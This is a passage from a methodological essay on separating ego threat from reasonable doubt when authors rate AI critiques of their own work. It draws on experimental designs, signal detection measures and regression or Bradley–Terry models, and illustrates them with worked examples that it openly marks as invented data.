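| Coverage of the required aspects (5-point scale) | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Support for its judgements (5-point scale) | 1.28 | 0.31 |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | 1.15 | 0.37 |

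Padding mostly made reviews look more thorough, but a favourable verdict improved authors' opinions of every aspect of the review. On the five-point scales, the largest gap between favourable and rejecting reviews was in how well the reviewer had supported their judgements, a question on which people were instructed to consider whether the arguments were correct. So authors thought the reasoning in rejecting reviews was worse, as well as disliking those reviews.

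The padding trial shows that non-authors' ratings aren't a neutral standard either. AI critiques can be long, and Goldberg and colleagues point out that length or positivity could have influenced the results of an earlier study, in which authors found GPT-4's reviews more helpful than some human ones.

### What the matching leaves open

The control for review quality is coarse. Review quality has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, based on Goldberg and colleagues' statistical model, so two reviews more than a standard deviation apart can still count as matched. The non-authors' scores were also noisy. When two people scored the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they ranked them in opposite orders about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. Still, these weaknesses probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if non-authors had favoured the accepting review by the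 full point in every pair, authors would have favoured it by about 0.4 points more.

Authors' private knowledge is harder to dismiss. A review that recommends rejection probably makes more criticisms, and so more mistakes that only the author notices. Matching can pair that review with one that has no such mistakes, as if the two were equal. Some authors may also have had reasonable doubts about a reviewer who wanted their paper rejected.

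The authors may also have been disappointed about the outcome. A negative recommendation makes publication less likely, and a researcher can resent losing a publication without feeling any less able. Goldberg and colleagues' volunteers had nothing to gain from scoring a review harshly, since the scores didn't affect the reviewers or the decisions about papers. That makes tactical scoring unlikely, but some volunteers may still have scored harshly out of resentment.

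The 1.41 points therefore tell us a lot about how strongly a verdict affects authors' ratings, and much less about ego threat.

### Crossing authorship, verdict and validity

Goldberg and colleagues had to use whatever the reviewers had written. Researchers who study AI critiques can control what each critique contains, so they can use a crossed design to test all eight combinations of authorship (one's own work or someone else's), verdict (critical or favourable) and validity (real or invented faults).

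Suppose the student's scholarship essay contradicts itself but clearly names the university she wants to attend. One critique correctly points out the contradiction, and another wrongly says that she never names a university. Each critique has two versions, one calling the essay strong apart from this problem and one calling it weak because of it. The student rates one of the four, and someone with no stake in her essay rates the same one.

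Invented faults might seem a strange thing to include, but they help to separate knowledge of the work from self-protection:

| Why authors might differ from non-authors | Real faults | Invented faults |
|---|---|---|
| They know the work better | Authors accept more of them | Authors accept fewer |
| They are protecting their self-image | Authors accept fewer | Authors accept fewer |
| They reasonably doubt critics who disagree with them | Authors accept fewer | Authors accept fewer |

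A study in which every criticism identifies a real fault couldn't show whether authors who reject criticism are also better at spotting bad criticism. Self-protection and reasonable doubt both make an author need a more convincing criticism before she accepts it as correct. The crossed design can't by itself tell the two apart, so researchers also need to know what authors believed beforehand.

### Choosing the non-authors

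The simplest approach is to have separate readers rate the same critique of the same work. Differences between critiques then can't explain why authors and readers disagree. But people who volunteer their writing may differ from people who volunteer to read, for example in how generously they score. In Goldberg and colleagues' model, authors varied more in leniency than any other group did.

A swap avoids this by having everyone write something, then rate a critique of their own work and a critique of a partner's, so researchers can compare each person's two ratings. But the first rating may affect the second. Someone who has just read that her essay is weak may enjoy seeing a partner's essay criticised, or may be sick of the critic. Researchers can randomise the order and check whether the results hold when they use only each person's first rating.

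Neither approach gives readers the author's knowledge. Researchers could narrow that gap by showing readers a note the author wrote beforehand about what she was trying to do, giving them plenty of time, and testing whether they understood the work. Programmers could run the code and explain what it does. But a reader who spends an hour with someone else's program may start to feel protective of it, and the study would then underestimate the drop in ratings specific to authors.

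A swap with well-informed readers is probably the best design. Even then, researchers can't randomly assign who wrote an essay, so some differences between authors and readers will remain.

### Varying the verdict

Researchers could let the model give its honest verdict on each piece of work. This is realistic and involves no deception, but worse work would get more critical verdicts, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the work's quality.

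Researchers could instead assign verdicts at random, as in the experiments that Fong and colleagues pooled. That separates the verdict from the essay's quality, but it also makes some verdicts wrong, and the writer of an excellent essay would be right to reject a scathing one.

As a compromise, researchers can assign verdicts at random but only to middling work, where independent readers would find either verdict defensible. They would then learn little about how people respond to criticism of excellent or terrible work, even though people whose work is terrible may feel the most threatened.

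The two versions of the critique should name the same faults in the same order, be equally long and polite, and differ only in their overall judgement. Harsher critiques usually name more faults too, so this comparison will probably understate how much ratings fall in ordinary use. A third version that names more real faults would show how much the number of faults matters.

### Real and invented faults

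The most natural method is to collect ordinary AI critiques and have experts judge afterwards which criticisms are valid, but going by the study by Kim and colleagues, most of them would be. The invalid criticisms might also be about more obscure points, so people could treat them differently for reasons unrelated to validity.

Many benchmark designers plant faults in the work so that they know exactly what a critic should find. This doesn't suit a study of authors, because a student will notice if somebody has moved a paragraph in her essay, and criticism of that paragraph is no longer criticism of her work.

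Planted faults can also be too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models each review code describing 42 computer hardware designs. Across the 504 pairings of model and design, the models missed the real bug 28 times but missed a bug created by changing a single operator only 9 times. Critics may also find faults that nobody planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each document, and its scoring rules counted any other error a critic correctly identified as a false positive.

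It makes more sense to leave the author's work unchanged and add false criticisms to the critique. These could be obviously silly, which would make authors look discerning, or accidentally true, which would make them look defensive. To reduce both risks, researchers can use mistakes that AI models have made about similar work, ask outsiders how plausible each one sounds, and have experts check that it is false of this piece. They can tell participants at the start that some of the criticisms may be wrong, which is true of any AI critique, and say afterwards which ones were.

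### Establishing validity for code

Researchers can test code by running it, but passing the tests doesn't show that a program is correct. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six AI models review short programs, including 424 that had passed an audit and counted as correct. When the models had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, at least one of them rejected 135 of these programs. Closer checks found that 77 of the 135 were defective, often only on unusual inputs such as extremely large numbers, and another 29 were ambiguous. With corrected labels, the models' rate of false rejections fell from 16.0% to 5.9%.

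Farrag also found that the test code released with an earlier study described its checks for one set of problems but never ran them, so 252 buggy programs passed.

A failed test doesn't prove that work is faulty either. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly buggy designs worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs the models seemed to have missed.

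A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. One model in Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. An author who rejects a wrong explanation is right, even though her code has a bug. Researchers should therefore check each criticism separately. If the criticism is that the program fails, it should include an input that causes the failure. The researchers can then run the program on that input and have a person compare the result with the written requirements.

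For claims about maintainability, there is no such test, and a panel of experienced programmers is probably the best available standard.

### Establishing validity for writing, plans and reasoning

Readers often disagree about criticisms of writing, even when the text is very short. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) took 326 short stories and made three damaged versions of each by deleting a sentence, swapping two neighbouring sentences, or machine-translating the story into German and back ten times. Eight AI models gave feedback on the stories, and three people judged each of 1,920 pieces of feedback.

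The judges answered separate questions, and how well they agreed depended on the question. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored:

- 0.61 on whether a suggestion was specific to the story
- 0.40 on whether following it would improve the story
- 0.33 on whether it would fix the story's biggest problem
- 0.15 on whether they agreed with feedback that called a story perfect as it was

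With agreement this low, labelling each criticism "valid" or "invalid" would hide a lot of doubt. Researchers could record what share of a panel accepts each criticism and use the clearest cases for the main comparison. They could also have everyone summarise the same article, so that more criticisms, such as "you left out the cost", can be checked against it. But people may care less about a summary than about a story or a scholarship essay, and a study of ego threat needs work that people care about.

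Criticisms of plans can also be clearly right or wrong if everyone starts from the same brief, with a fixed budget, staff and deadline. A panel can then check whether a plan exceeds the budget or omits a requirement. To test predictions such as "customers won't pay this price", researchers could have people write plans for a simulated business, then simulate each plan many times to average out luck. An author could still reasonably object that real customers don't behave like simulated ones.

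When studying criticism of people's reasoning, researchers would do best to start with steps that don't follow, because proof-checking software or careful readers can confirm those errors. They can leave disputes about premises for later.

An author who can confirm a fault in five seconds can't easily protect herself by denying it. The study therefore works best with faults that the researchers can verify but the author can't verify at a glance. That may mean letting her reread the proof or program but withholding the proof-checker or tests until she has answered.

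### Asking authors what they expect

How much an author can reasonably doubt a critique depends on how good she thought her work was beforehand, so researchers have to ask her before she reads it. Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026), in *Performance-Feedback*, did this with 847 people in the United Kingdom. Each wrote a short essay inspired by a picture, knowing that ten people would grade it from 1 to 5, and then estimated its average grade. In a later session, most of them read comments from one of the ten graders, chosen at random, who wasn't allowed to mention the grade. The writers then estimated their average again.

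Writers read comments on their essays but never saw the grade the commenter had given. The gap between that grade and the one the writer expected measures how good or bad the news was. One writer expected a 2, read comments from someone who had given the essay a 3, and raised the estimate to 2.3. Among the 561 writers in this analysis, each point of the gap moved the new estimate about 0.45 points toward the hidden grade. Writers responded slightly more to good news than to bad, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

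That is evidence against strong self-protection, at least in how people interpret comments. But we can't infer from it how they would have rated the comments. A writer could lower her estimate, accept that the grader was right and still give the comments a thumbs-down. Also, few people's self-image can have depended much on a 15-minute essay about a picture.

Some other results from the experiment would affect the design of an AI version:

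- Graders wrote more kindly when they knew the writer would read their comments. Comments on essays they had graded 2 were about as positive as confidential comments on essays graded 3. AI models may soften their critiques too, so researchers should ask non-authors what grade they would infer from the critique alone.
- Some writers could choose between a bonus that depended on their essay's ranking and a lottery. Those with more positive comments were more likely to bet on their essay, even after accounting for the grade they now expected. The tone wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause, but this is a reason to measure more than beliefs.
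- The bonus depended on the grades, so a critical comment was also bad news about money. An AI version should pay everyone the same, or at least make clear that the critic's opinion doesn't affect the payment.

Benoît and colleagues chose not to ask writers to guess the hidden grade. Asking before the second estimate might have suggested how to calculate it, and asking afterwards might have led writers to give a guess that fitted their estimate. Any question about expectations could similarly affect authors' ratings, because an author who has just predicted a 4 may feel committed to defending that prediction. Researchers could ask a random half of the authors for a prediction and check whether the other half rate the critique differently.

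Non-authors also need a baseline. Rashkin and colleagues had their judges write their own feedback on each story before reading the model's. A study of AI critiques could do the same and also ask non-authors to predict the grade.

### Removing the effect of expectations

Researchers can also remove most of the effect of expectations by adapting Thaler's method. An author names a score that she thinks her essay's true average is equally likely to be above or below. An AI judge that is either always right or always wrong then tells her that the true average is higher or lower. If she trusts the judge more when it says "higher", that suggests self-protection.

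Two of Thaler's checks are worth copying. The first was to include neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Participants' trust in messages about these fell between their trust in welcome and unwelcome political news, which suggests that they were too trusting of good news and too suspicious of bad news. The second was to ask for a lower and an upper estimate, to see whether people had misunderstood the instruction to name a midpoint. The political results were similar among people whose guess was exactly halfway between their two estimates.

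Averages can hide differences between people. In Thaler's *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020), only men were biased about their own performance, but men and women were similarly biased on political questions, so the men probably weren't more biased in general. They may have cared more about beating others on a political quiz. Researchers studying critiques should therefore ask authors how much they care about being good at the kind of work being critiqued.

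Feedback of only "higher" or "lower" contains no argument to assess, so this method can't replace the crossed design. The same authors could do it as a separate task, which would show whether those who distrust unwelcome scores also reject criticism of real faults.

### Measuring the reactions separately

After the critique, researchers need at least four answers from every participant: their overall preference, how they feel, whether each criticism is correct, and whether acting on it would help. If participants judge each criticism separately, an author can agree that her essay contradicts itself but reject a complaint about her university.

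The study's questions need careful wording because some existing questionnaires combine reactions that it has to keep apart. Goldberg and colleagues' guidance for rating constructiveness mentions both practical suggestions and politeness. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) has a question about feelings that asks how negative or positive the feedback was, which an author could answer accurately without revealing how she felt. Its fairness questions also ask whether the feedback was constructive and offered helpful suggestions. Other parts of that questionnaire are useful, as they ask about the reviewer separately, for example whether they were polite, and measure people's confidence in their writing before and after the feedback.

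Most participants should give their overall preference first, because users normally click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without answering other questions beforehand. They should then report their feelings and judge the individual criticisms last, because in the experiment by Swann and colleagues, the verdict affected mood less when people judged accuracy first. Giving some participants the reverse order would show whether thinking about accuracy also changes the overall rating.

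If authors revise their work, new readers should score both versions without knowing which is which. Benoît and colleagues let 188 writers edit their essays, and 37% did. The edited essays' average score rose from 3.09 to 3.27 when new graders scored them. The same graders also scored the unedited essays, whose average barely changed (3.10 to 3.11), so more generous grading doesn't explain the improvement. But the writers chose whether to edit, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if everyone had edited.

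### Lowering the threat without changing the critique

Even with all these measurements, researchers would mostly be inferring self-protection from whatever the other factors don't explain. A more direct test is to lower the threat and see whether the ratings change.

A random half of the participants could do a short self-affirmation exercise before reading the critique, such as writing about a value that matters to them and is unrelated to the work. The other half would write about something neutral for the same length of time, because a few minutes' delay might calm people down by itself. Everyone would then read the same kinds of critique.

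The exercise gives an author no new reason to think that her essay is good or that the critic is unreliable, so a purely Bayesian author should give the same ratings with or without it. Gentler wording wouldn't work for this test because it can make a fault seem less serious. Nor would telling authors that most first drafts have the same problem, since that is information about the draft.

If authors accept more criticisms after the exercise and non-authors don't, threat probably contributed to the authors' low ratings. If both groups accept more, the exercise may have put people in an agreeable mood. Authors may also accept more of the invented faults. That would still fit a lower threshold for accepting criticism, but it would mean that feeling secure hadn't made them better judges.

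If the ratings don't change, researchers need to know whether the exercise worked. They could ask participants how secure they feel just before and just after the critique. Unchanged ratings would count against self-protection only if the critique made authors in the neutral group feel less secure and the exercise clearly reduced that effect.

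## Calculating how much of a low rating is self-protection

None of the studies described so far collected everything this calculation needs, so the data here are invented. Suppose authors and non-authors rate critiques of essays on a seven-point scale. Each critique has two versions that name the same faults, one with a favourable verdict and one with a critical verdict.

| Average rating (invented) | Favourable verdict | Critical verdict | Fall |
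|---|---|---|---|
| Non-authors | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Authors | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The author-specific drop is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 points. Subtracting the non-authors' drop removes the effect of anything that lowers both groups' ratings equally, such as the critical version reading a little less smoothly.

### Why 1.2 isn't yet a measure of ego threat

Authors rated the favourable critiques 0.4 points higher than non-authors did and the critical ones 0.8 points lower. If both groups use the scale in the same way, a third of the 1.2-point drop could come from enjoying praise. But if authors are 0.4 points more generous about everything, the whole drop comes from their reaction to criticism. A third version of each critique, with no overall verdict, would help to distinguish these explanations.

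Authors' reaction to criticism could also have causes other than self-protection. They may have noticed mistakes in the critique that non-authors missed, or reasonably doubted a critic who disagreed with them. They are also the only ones who have to do the work a critique calls for, such as restructuring the essay.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Judgements of individual criticisms can narrow this down. Suppose the critiques contain both valid and invented criticisms, and authors and non-authors say whether they accept each one. Non-authors accept 80% of the valid criticisms and 30% of the invented ones. Authors accept 60% of the valid criticisms and 14% of the invented ones.

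Authors would have looked stubborn if every criticism had been valid, and discerning if every one had been invented. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a similar example from memory research. Someone who claims to recognise all 25 faces they studied may have an excellent memory or may just say yes to every face, and only a test that includes new faces can show which.

Signal detection theory is a method for separating these two possibilities. Applied to critiques, it assumes that each criticism seems convincing to some degree, and that valid ones seem more convincing on average. The person accepts any criticism that is convincing enough. Two numbers then describe their judgements:

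- Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart valid and invented criticisms seem on average, in standard deviations. Zero means the person can't tell them apart.
- The acceptance threshold, written c, is how convincing a criticism has to be, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive number means the person is demanding, and a negative number means they accept criticism easily.

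Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. H is the share of valid criticisms the person accepts, F is the share of invented ones, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

| Invented data | Non-authors | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| H, valid criticisms accepted | 80% | 60% |
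| F, invented criticisms accepted | 30% | 14% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −0.52 | −1.08 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| Threshold, c | −0.16 | 0.41 |

Authors can tell valid criticisms from invented ones about as well as non-authors can, but their threshold for accepting either kind is 0.57 standard deviations higher.

Equal sensitivity is some evidence that better knowledge of the work wasn't why authors rejected criticism. Better knowledge should make valid criticisms more convincing and invented ones less convincing, which would raise d′. The evidence isn't conclusive, because authors might know more but also resist the most accurate criticisms hardest, and the two effects could cancel out.

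The formulas also assume that the convincingness of valid and invented criticisms follows bell curves of equal width. If it doesn't, a change in threshold can look like a change in sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that testing this assumption requires graded answers rather than yes-or-no ones. Researchers could ask people to rate each criticism on a six-point scale from "definitely wrong" to "definitely right", which gives five cut-offs between rejecting and accepting. They could then calculate z(H) and z(F) at each cut-off and plot one against the other. If the assumption holds, the points should fall on a line with a slope of 1.

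### Other reasons for a high threshold

It is tempting to call the higher threshold self-protection, but a confident author with no such motive could have the same one. We can see this by expressing each threshold as a likelihood ratio, β. This is how many times more likely a criticism that convincing would have to be if it were valid than if it were invented:

ln β = ½ [z(F)² − z(H)²]

This gives β = 0.81 for non-authors and 1.74 for authors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses a standard formula for the best possible threshold when people check AI-assisted work for errors. Relabelled for critiques, it is:

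best β = [P(invented) / P(valid)] × [(value of rejecting an invented criticism + cost of accepting one) / (value of accepting a valid criticism + cost of rejecting one)]

If all the values and costs are equal, the second bracket is 1 and the threshold depends only on the person's expectations. A non-author who expects 55% of the criticisms to be valid should use a threshold of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.8. An author who thinks well of her essay might expect only 37% to be valid, and should use about 1.7. Both would then accept exactly the shares in the table without any self-protection.

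The second bracket could also account for the whole difference. Suppose the author has the same expectations as the non-author but more to lose by accepting an invented criticism, since she might spend the night rewriting a sound paragraph. If mistakes of that kind matter about 2.1 times as much to her, her threshold should again be about 1.7. Ego threat would also fit into this bracket, because accepting a valid criticism is worth less to her if it hurts. The threshold depends on all of these, so we can't tell from c which of them changed.

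A higher c also doesn't prove that authors are applying a stricter standard. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated people judging whether lines were long or short. Tails on the ends made the lines look longer or shorter than they were, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The simulated people always called a line long if it looked longer than 6 cm, so their standard never changed. The illusion still changed c but not d′. When the researchers changed the standard instead of the lines' appearance, they got similar results.

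In the same way, authors may hold criticism to the same standard as non-authors do but find every criticism 0.57 standard deviations less convincing. An author who thinks "that's probably right, but I won't admit it" could have the same c as one who can't see the problem.

More elaborate comparisons of what people believe may not help much either. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* analyses a model of people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. For each such person, a purely Bayesian person with different starting beliefs would reach the same conclusions from any evidence. Comparing how groups with different starting beliefs respond to evidence therefore can't reveal motives. Finding a Bayesian explanation for authors' ratings also doesn't show that they had no motive.

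Personality questionnaires haven't worked well so far as a way around this problem. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) measured people's thresholds for accepting true and false statements about politics and COVID-19 vaccines. They defined myside bias as a lower threshold for statements that suit one's views. If people are protecting cherished beliefs, the bias should be weaker among those with high self-esteem, who have less need to protect them. If the bias comes from strong prior beliefs, it should be weaker among people who readily admit they might be wrong. Across the two studies, none of the traits measured was robustly associated with either the bias or the overall threshold.

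Their comparison of two thresholds is still useful. If critiques contained invented praise as well as invented faults, researchers could calculate a threshold for accepting each. Authors who are sceptical of everything an AI system says would have high thresholds for both. Confident authors and self-protective ones would both have a low threshold for praise and a high one for criticism, so the comparison could rule out general scepticism but couldn't distinguish confidence from self-protection.

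### Adding an exercise that lowers threat

To separate self-protection from reasonable doubt, researchers need to change one without changing the other. Suppose they use the self-affirmation exercise described earlier, with half of each group writing about something neutral instead. In the invented data, the neutral group gives the ratings in the first table, and the exercise affects only authors who receive a critical verdict:

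| Average rating (invented) | Favourable verdict | Critical verdict | Fall | Author-specific drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-authors, either task | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | |
| Authors, neutral task | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Authors, self-affirmation | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The exercise reduced the drop by 0.5 points. The writers had no new reason to trust the critic or doubt their essays, so this reduction is evidence of self-protection.

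If the exercise had also reduced the fall in non-authors' ratings from 0.4 to 0.2, the author-specific drop after the exercise would have been 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Only 0.3 points would then count as evidence of self-protection, and the rest would look like a general improvement in mood.

The remaining 0.7 may include reasonable doubt, private knowledge of the essay and annoyance about the extra work. It may also include more self-protection, since a few minutes of writing about one's values probably doesn't remove all the threat. So the 0.5 is better read as the part of the drop that this exercise could shift, and it would be wrong to report that 42% of the drop was self-protection and 58% was something else.

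We can use authors' judgements of individual criticisms to check whether the exercise just made them less careful, so that they accepted everything. Suppose that after the exercise they accept 68% of valid criticisms and 20% of invented ones. Their threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.19, but their sensitivity, which carelessness should have lowered, is 1.31, almost the same as before.

An effect of this size is also hard to measure. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and 200 people in each of the eight groups rate one critique each. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.6 for the 1.2-point drop and from about −0.1 to 1.1 for the 0.5-point reduction, so even with 1,600 people the researchers couldn't rule out that the exercise did nothing. They would need about 4,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 0.5. They could need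 far fewer if each person rated several critiques.

### The same calculation as a regression

Researchers would normally do this with a regression, which can take other differences into account at the same time. Let A be 1 for authors and 0 for non-authors, and let C be 1 for a critical verdict and 0 for a favourable one. The first table becomes:

rating = 5.0 + 0.4A − 0.4C − 1.2(A × C)

For an author who reads a critical verdict, this gives 5.0 + 0.4 − 0.4 − 1.2 = 3.8. The last coefficient, for the authorship-by-verdict term, is the negative of the author-specific drop. The second table adds the term 0.5(A × C × E), where E is 1 for people who did the self-affirmation exercise. With real data, the regression would also need terms for E, A × E and C × E, whose coefficients are all zero here.

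To allow for reasonable doubt, researchers can add to the regression the score each person expected the essay to get before they read the critique. They also need to add that score multiplied by C, because reasonable doubt should make confident people's ratings fall further after a critical verdict. The expected score alone only accounts for confident people giving higher or lower ratings overall.

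Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used a similar regression to detect motives in a different way. They randomly assigned people to argue for or against real US ballot propositions. Some people learned their side before reading about the proposition and others afterwards. A Bayesian should end up with the same opinion in either order. Among people who learned their side afterwards, those arguing for a proposition were 7.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Learning the side first widened this gap by another 4.7 points.

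In another experiment, Little and Nunnari told people which party's politicians had endorsed a proposition, rather than assigning them a side to argue. People found reasons that suited their party's position more persuasive, as a self-protective author might find praise more persuasive than criticism, but the order of the reasons made no difference. The persuasiveness ratings alone would have suggested a motive that the stricter test, based on order, didn't detect.

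A study of critiques could also vary the order. Half the participants would see the overall verdict before the individual criticisms, and half after. Everyone would judge the criticisms after reading both. If seeing "this is a weak essay" first makes authors reject more of the same criticisms, reasonable doubt can't easily explain it, because both groups have the same information when they answer. Order can affect memory for reasons unrelated to self-protection, so non-authors would need to do the same task for comparison.

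Thaler's higher-or-lower messages avoid the problem by giving people no information about whether the source is reliable. This also rules out some ordinary errors of reasoning, such as changing one's mind too little or ignoring how common something is.

### Pairwise choices

Many systems record only which of two responses a person picked, so there are no ratings to subtract. Suppose each person sees the favourable and critical versions of a critique side by side, and non-authors pick the favourable one 60% of the time while authors pick it 80% of the time. These figures are also invented.

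To include authorship in the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts choices from the difference between two responses' scores, let V be 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 for a critical one:

score = q + αV + λA + δ(A × V)

Here q is the quality of the response apart from its verdict, α is how much anyone prefers a favourable verdict, λ is how generous authors are in general, and δ is the extra preference among authors. When we subtract the critical version's score from the favourable version's, λ disappears because it is in both. So does q, provided that the two versions really are equally good. What remains is:

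ln [P(favourable) / P(critical)] = α + δA

For non-authors, ln(0.6/0.4) gives α = 0.41. For authors, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39, so δ = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. The odds that an author picks the favourable version are about 2.7 times the odds for a non-author. δ isn't comparable with the 1.2 points from the ratings because the units differ, and it has the same ambiguities. An exercise that lowers threat would need its own term here too.

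Because λ cancels out, harsh and generous raters don't distort pairwise choices. q cancels less reliably, because in ordinary preference data a flattering response usually names fewer faults as well as giving a kinder verdict. δ would then include authors' reactions to the missing faults. Pairs in which both responses give the same verdict contain no information about δ.

The result also depends on the question researchers ask. Suppose they show people one valid criticism and one invented one and ask which is correct. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that this choice involves no threshold, because the person only has to pick the more convincing criticism. With the sensitivities calculated earlier, non-authors and authors would both choose correctly about 83% of the time. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that authors accept criticism as readily as anyone else.

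### Harsh and generous raters

Ratings on a scale do need a correction for how generous people are. The model that Goldberg and colleagues fitted to their ratings of conference reviews is a good starting point. It splits the rating that person j gives to review i into three parts:

rating = quality of review i + offset of person j + leftover variation

A rater's offset is how generous or harsh that person is in general. The model assumes that offsets average zero but lets their variance differ between groups. The variance of the offsets was 0.780 times the variance of review quality among authors, and about 0.45 times among the other groups. The variance of quality was 0.581, so an author's offset had a standard deviation of about 0.67 points on the seven-point scale, compared with about 0.5 for everyone else.

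The leftover variation was larger than either, at 1.467 times the variance of quality. Given these figures, differences in quality accounted for only about 31% of the variance in single ratings by authors and 34% in single ratings by other people. A single thumbs-down is probably an even weaker measure of quality.

Part of the larger figure for authors, 0.780, could be the reaction to criticism that we are trying to measure, rather than a difference between strict and lenient authors. Each author rated reviews of at most two of their own papers, and a weak paper tends to get several negative reviews. Because the model has no term for the verdict, an author who marked all of those reviews down for being negative would look like a harsh rater.

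For the same reason, subtracting each person's average rating before the analysis can hide the effect. If an author rated only critical critiques, her average includes her reaction to them, so subtracting it removes that reaction. Subtracting the average preserves the difference between her ratings if she rated one favourable and one critical critique. Researchers should have each author rate both kinds where they can, and put the verdict and authorship-by-verdict terms in the same model as the per-person offsets.

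### Ceiling effects and small numbers

On a seven-point scale, an author who would have given a favourable critique a 9 can only give it a 7. Suppose a third of authors gave a favourable critique 7 but would have given it 8.5 on average on a longer scale. The authors' average for favourable critiques would then be 0.5 points too low, and the true author-specific drop would be 1.7 instead of 1.2. But if non-authors give almost everything a 7, their ratings can hardly fall after a critical verdict, which makes the author-specific drop look too large.

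The choice of question can help show how much of a low rating is self-protection. In the study by Goldberg and colleagues, overall scores were spread symmetrically around the middle of the scale, while scores for specific qualities such as constructiveness clustered towards the top.

Unequal steps on a scale can mislead even when nobody reaches the end of it. In the invented data, authors' acceptance rate was 20 percentage points lower than non-authors' for valid criticisms and 16 points lower for invented ones. In z units the two gaps are practically the same, at 0.59 and 0.56, so the larger percentage gap for valid criticisms is weak evidence that authors especially resist the truth. The gap for invented criticisms looks smaller in percentage points because a percentage close to zero has less room to fall. Researchers should check that any interaction still appears after a reasonable change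 of scale.

When researchers use non-authors' ratings to match critiques for quality, having too few raters per critique can make a real difference in quality look like bias among authors. Based on the variances that Goldberg and colleagues estimated, only about half the variance in the average rating from two non-authors reflects quality. If critical critiques are truly worse by 0.5 points, matching on that average removes only about half the difference, and the remaining 0.25 points look like bias. With eight non-authors per critique, about 0.1 points would remain.

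Signal detection theory is hard to apply when each person judges only a few criticisms. An author who judges three invented criticisms, with a 14% chance of accepting each, has a 64% chance of rejecting all three. Her F is then zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov describe several fixes. One is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total for each kind of criticism, which would turn 0 out of 3 into 0.5 out of 4. Wixted recommends improving the procedure first, which here would mean giving each person more criticisms to judge.

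Pooling everyone's answers avoids the zeros, although Stanislaw and Todorov advise it only for people with similar sensitivities and thresholds. Even with pooling, if each group gave 100 independent judgements of valid criticisms and 100 of invented ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ would extend about 0.55 either side of the estimate, so the claim that authors discriminate equally well would be a guess. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take about 3,000 judgements of each kind from each group.

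### Adjusting for something that threat has changed

Asking everyone how accurate the critique was and adding the answers to the regression can remove the effect that the study is looking for. Suppose a critical verdict lowers accuracy ratings by one point more among authors than among non-authors, and each point of accuracy goes with 0.8 points of overall rating. The adjustment then reduces the author-specific drop from 1.2 points to 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A researcher might report that two-thirds of the drop was honest disagreement about accuracy. But the threat may have caused that disagreement, by making authors find fault with criticism they would otherwise have accepted.

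In Goldberg and colleagues' study, authors gave lower scores to reviews that recommended rejecting their papers, both overall and on every specific quality. Using the specific scores as controls would have hidden much of the authors' bias.

When estimating how much threat lowers a rating, researchers also shouldn't adjust for mood, trust in the critic or opinions about its tone if people report them after reading the critique. Those reports may help to explain how threat lowers the rating. To adjust for accuracy, researchers should use the experts' judgements of each criticism. To adjust for tone, they can use non-authors' opinions.

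Measurements from before the critique are much safer, and can make the estimate more precise. When Little and Nunnari added people's initial support for each proposition to their regression, the estimated effect of learning one's side early fell from 6.0 to 3.8 points, probably because the groups differed by chance at the start, and its standard error fell from 1.9 to 1.1. In a study of critiques, the equivalent would be the author's own estimate of her essay's quality, given before she saw the critique.

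Researchers can make the same mistake when they exclude people who stopped reading halfway as routine quality control. If authors close a critique because it hurts, this removes the most threatened authors from the data, and the drop in ratings among those who remain will probably be smaller than the true drop.

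## Presenting criticism and collecting ratings with less threat

If an author closes a critique because it hurts and never rates it, no calculation can recover the missing rating. It may be better to reduce the threat beforehand, by changing how the AI presents its criticism and how the company asks for the rating. But a less threatening critique often contains less criticism. A change in presentation is an improvement only if the author still learns what is wrong, how serious it is and what to do about it.

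### Self-affirmation

The exercise proposed earlier, in which authors write about their values before reading a critique, comes from self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Steele introduced in 1988. *The Psychology of Self-Defense* (Sherman and Cohen, 2006) reviews the research on it. People want to feel that they are good and competent on the whole. Someone whose essay gets a bad review can accept the criticism and change, explain it away, or remind herself of something else she values, such as being a good friend. Steele's idea was that the third response makes the first easier, because her self-worth no longer depends on the essay.

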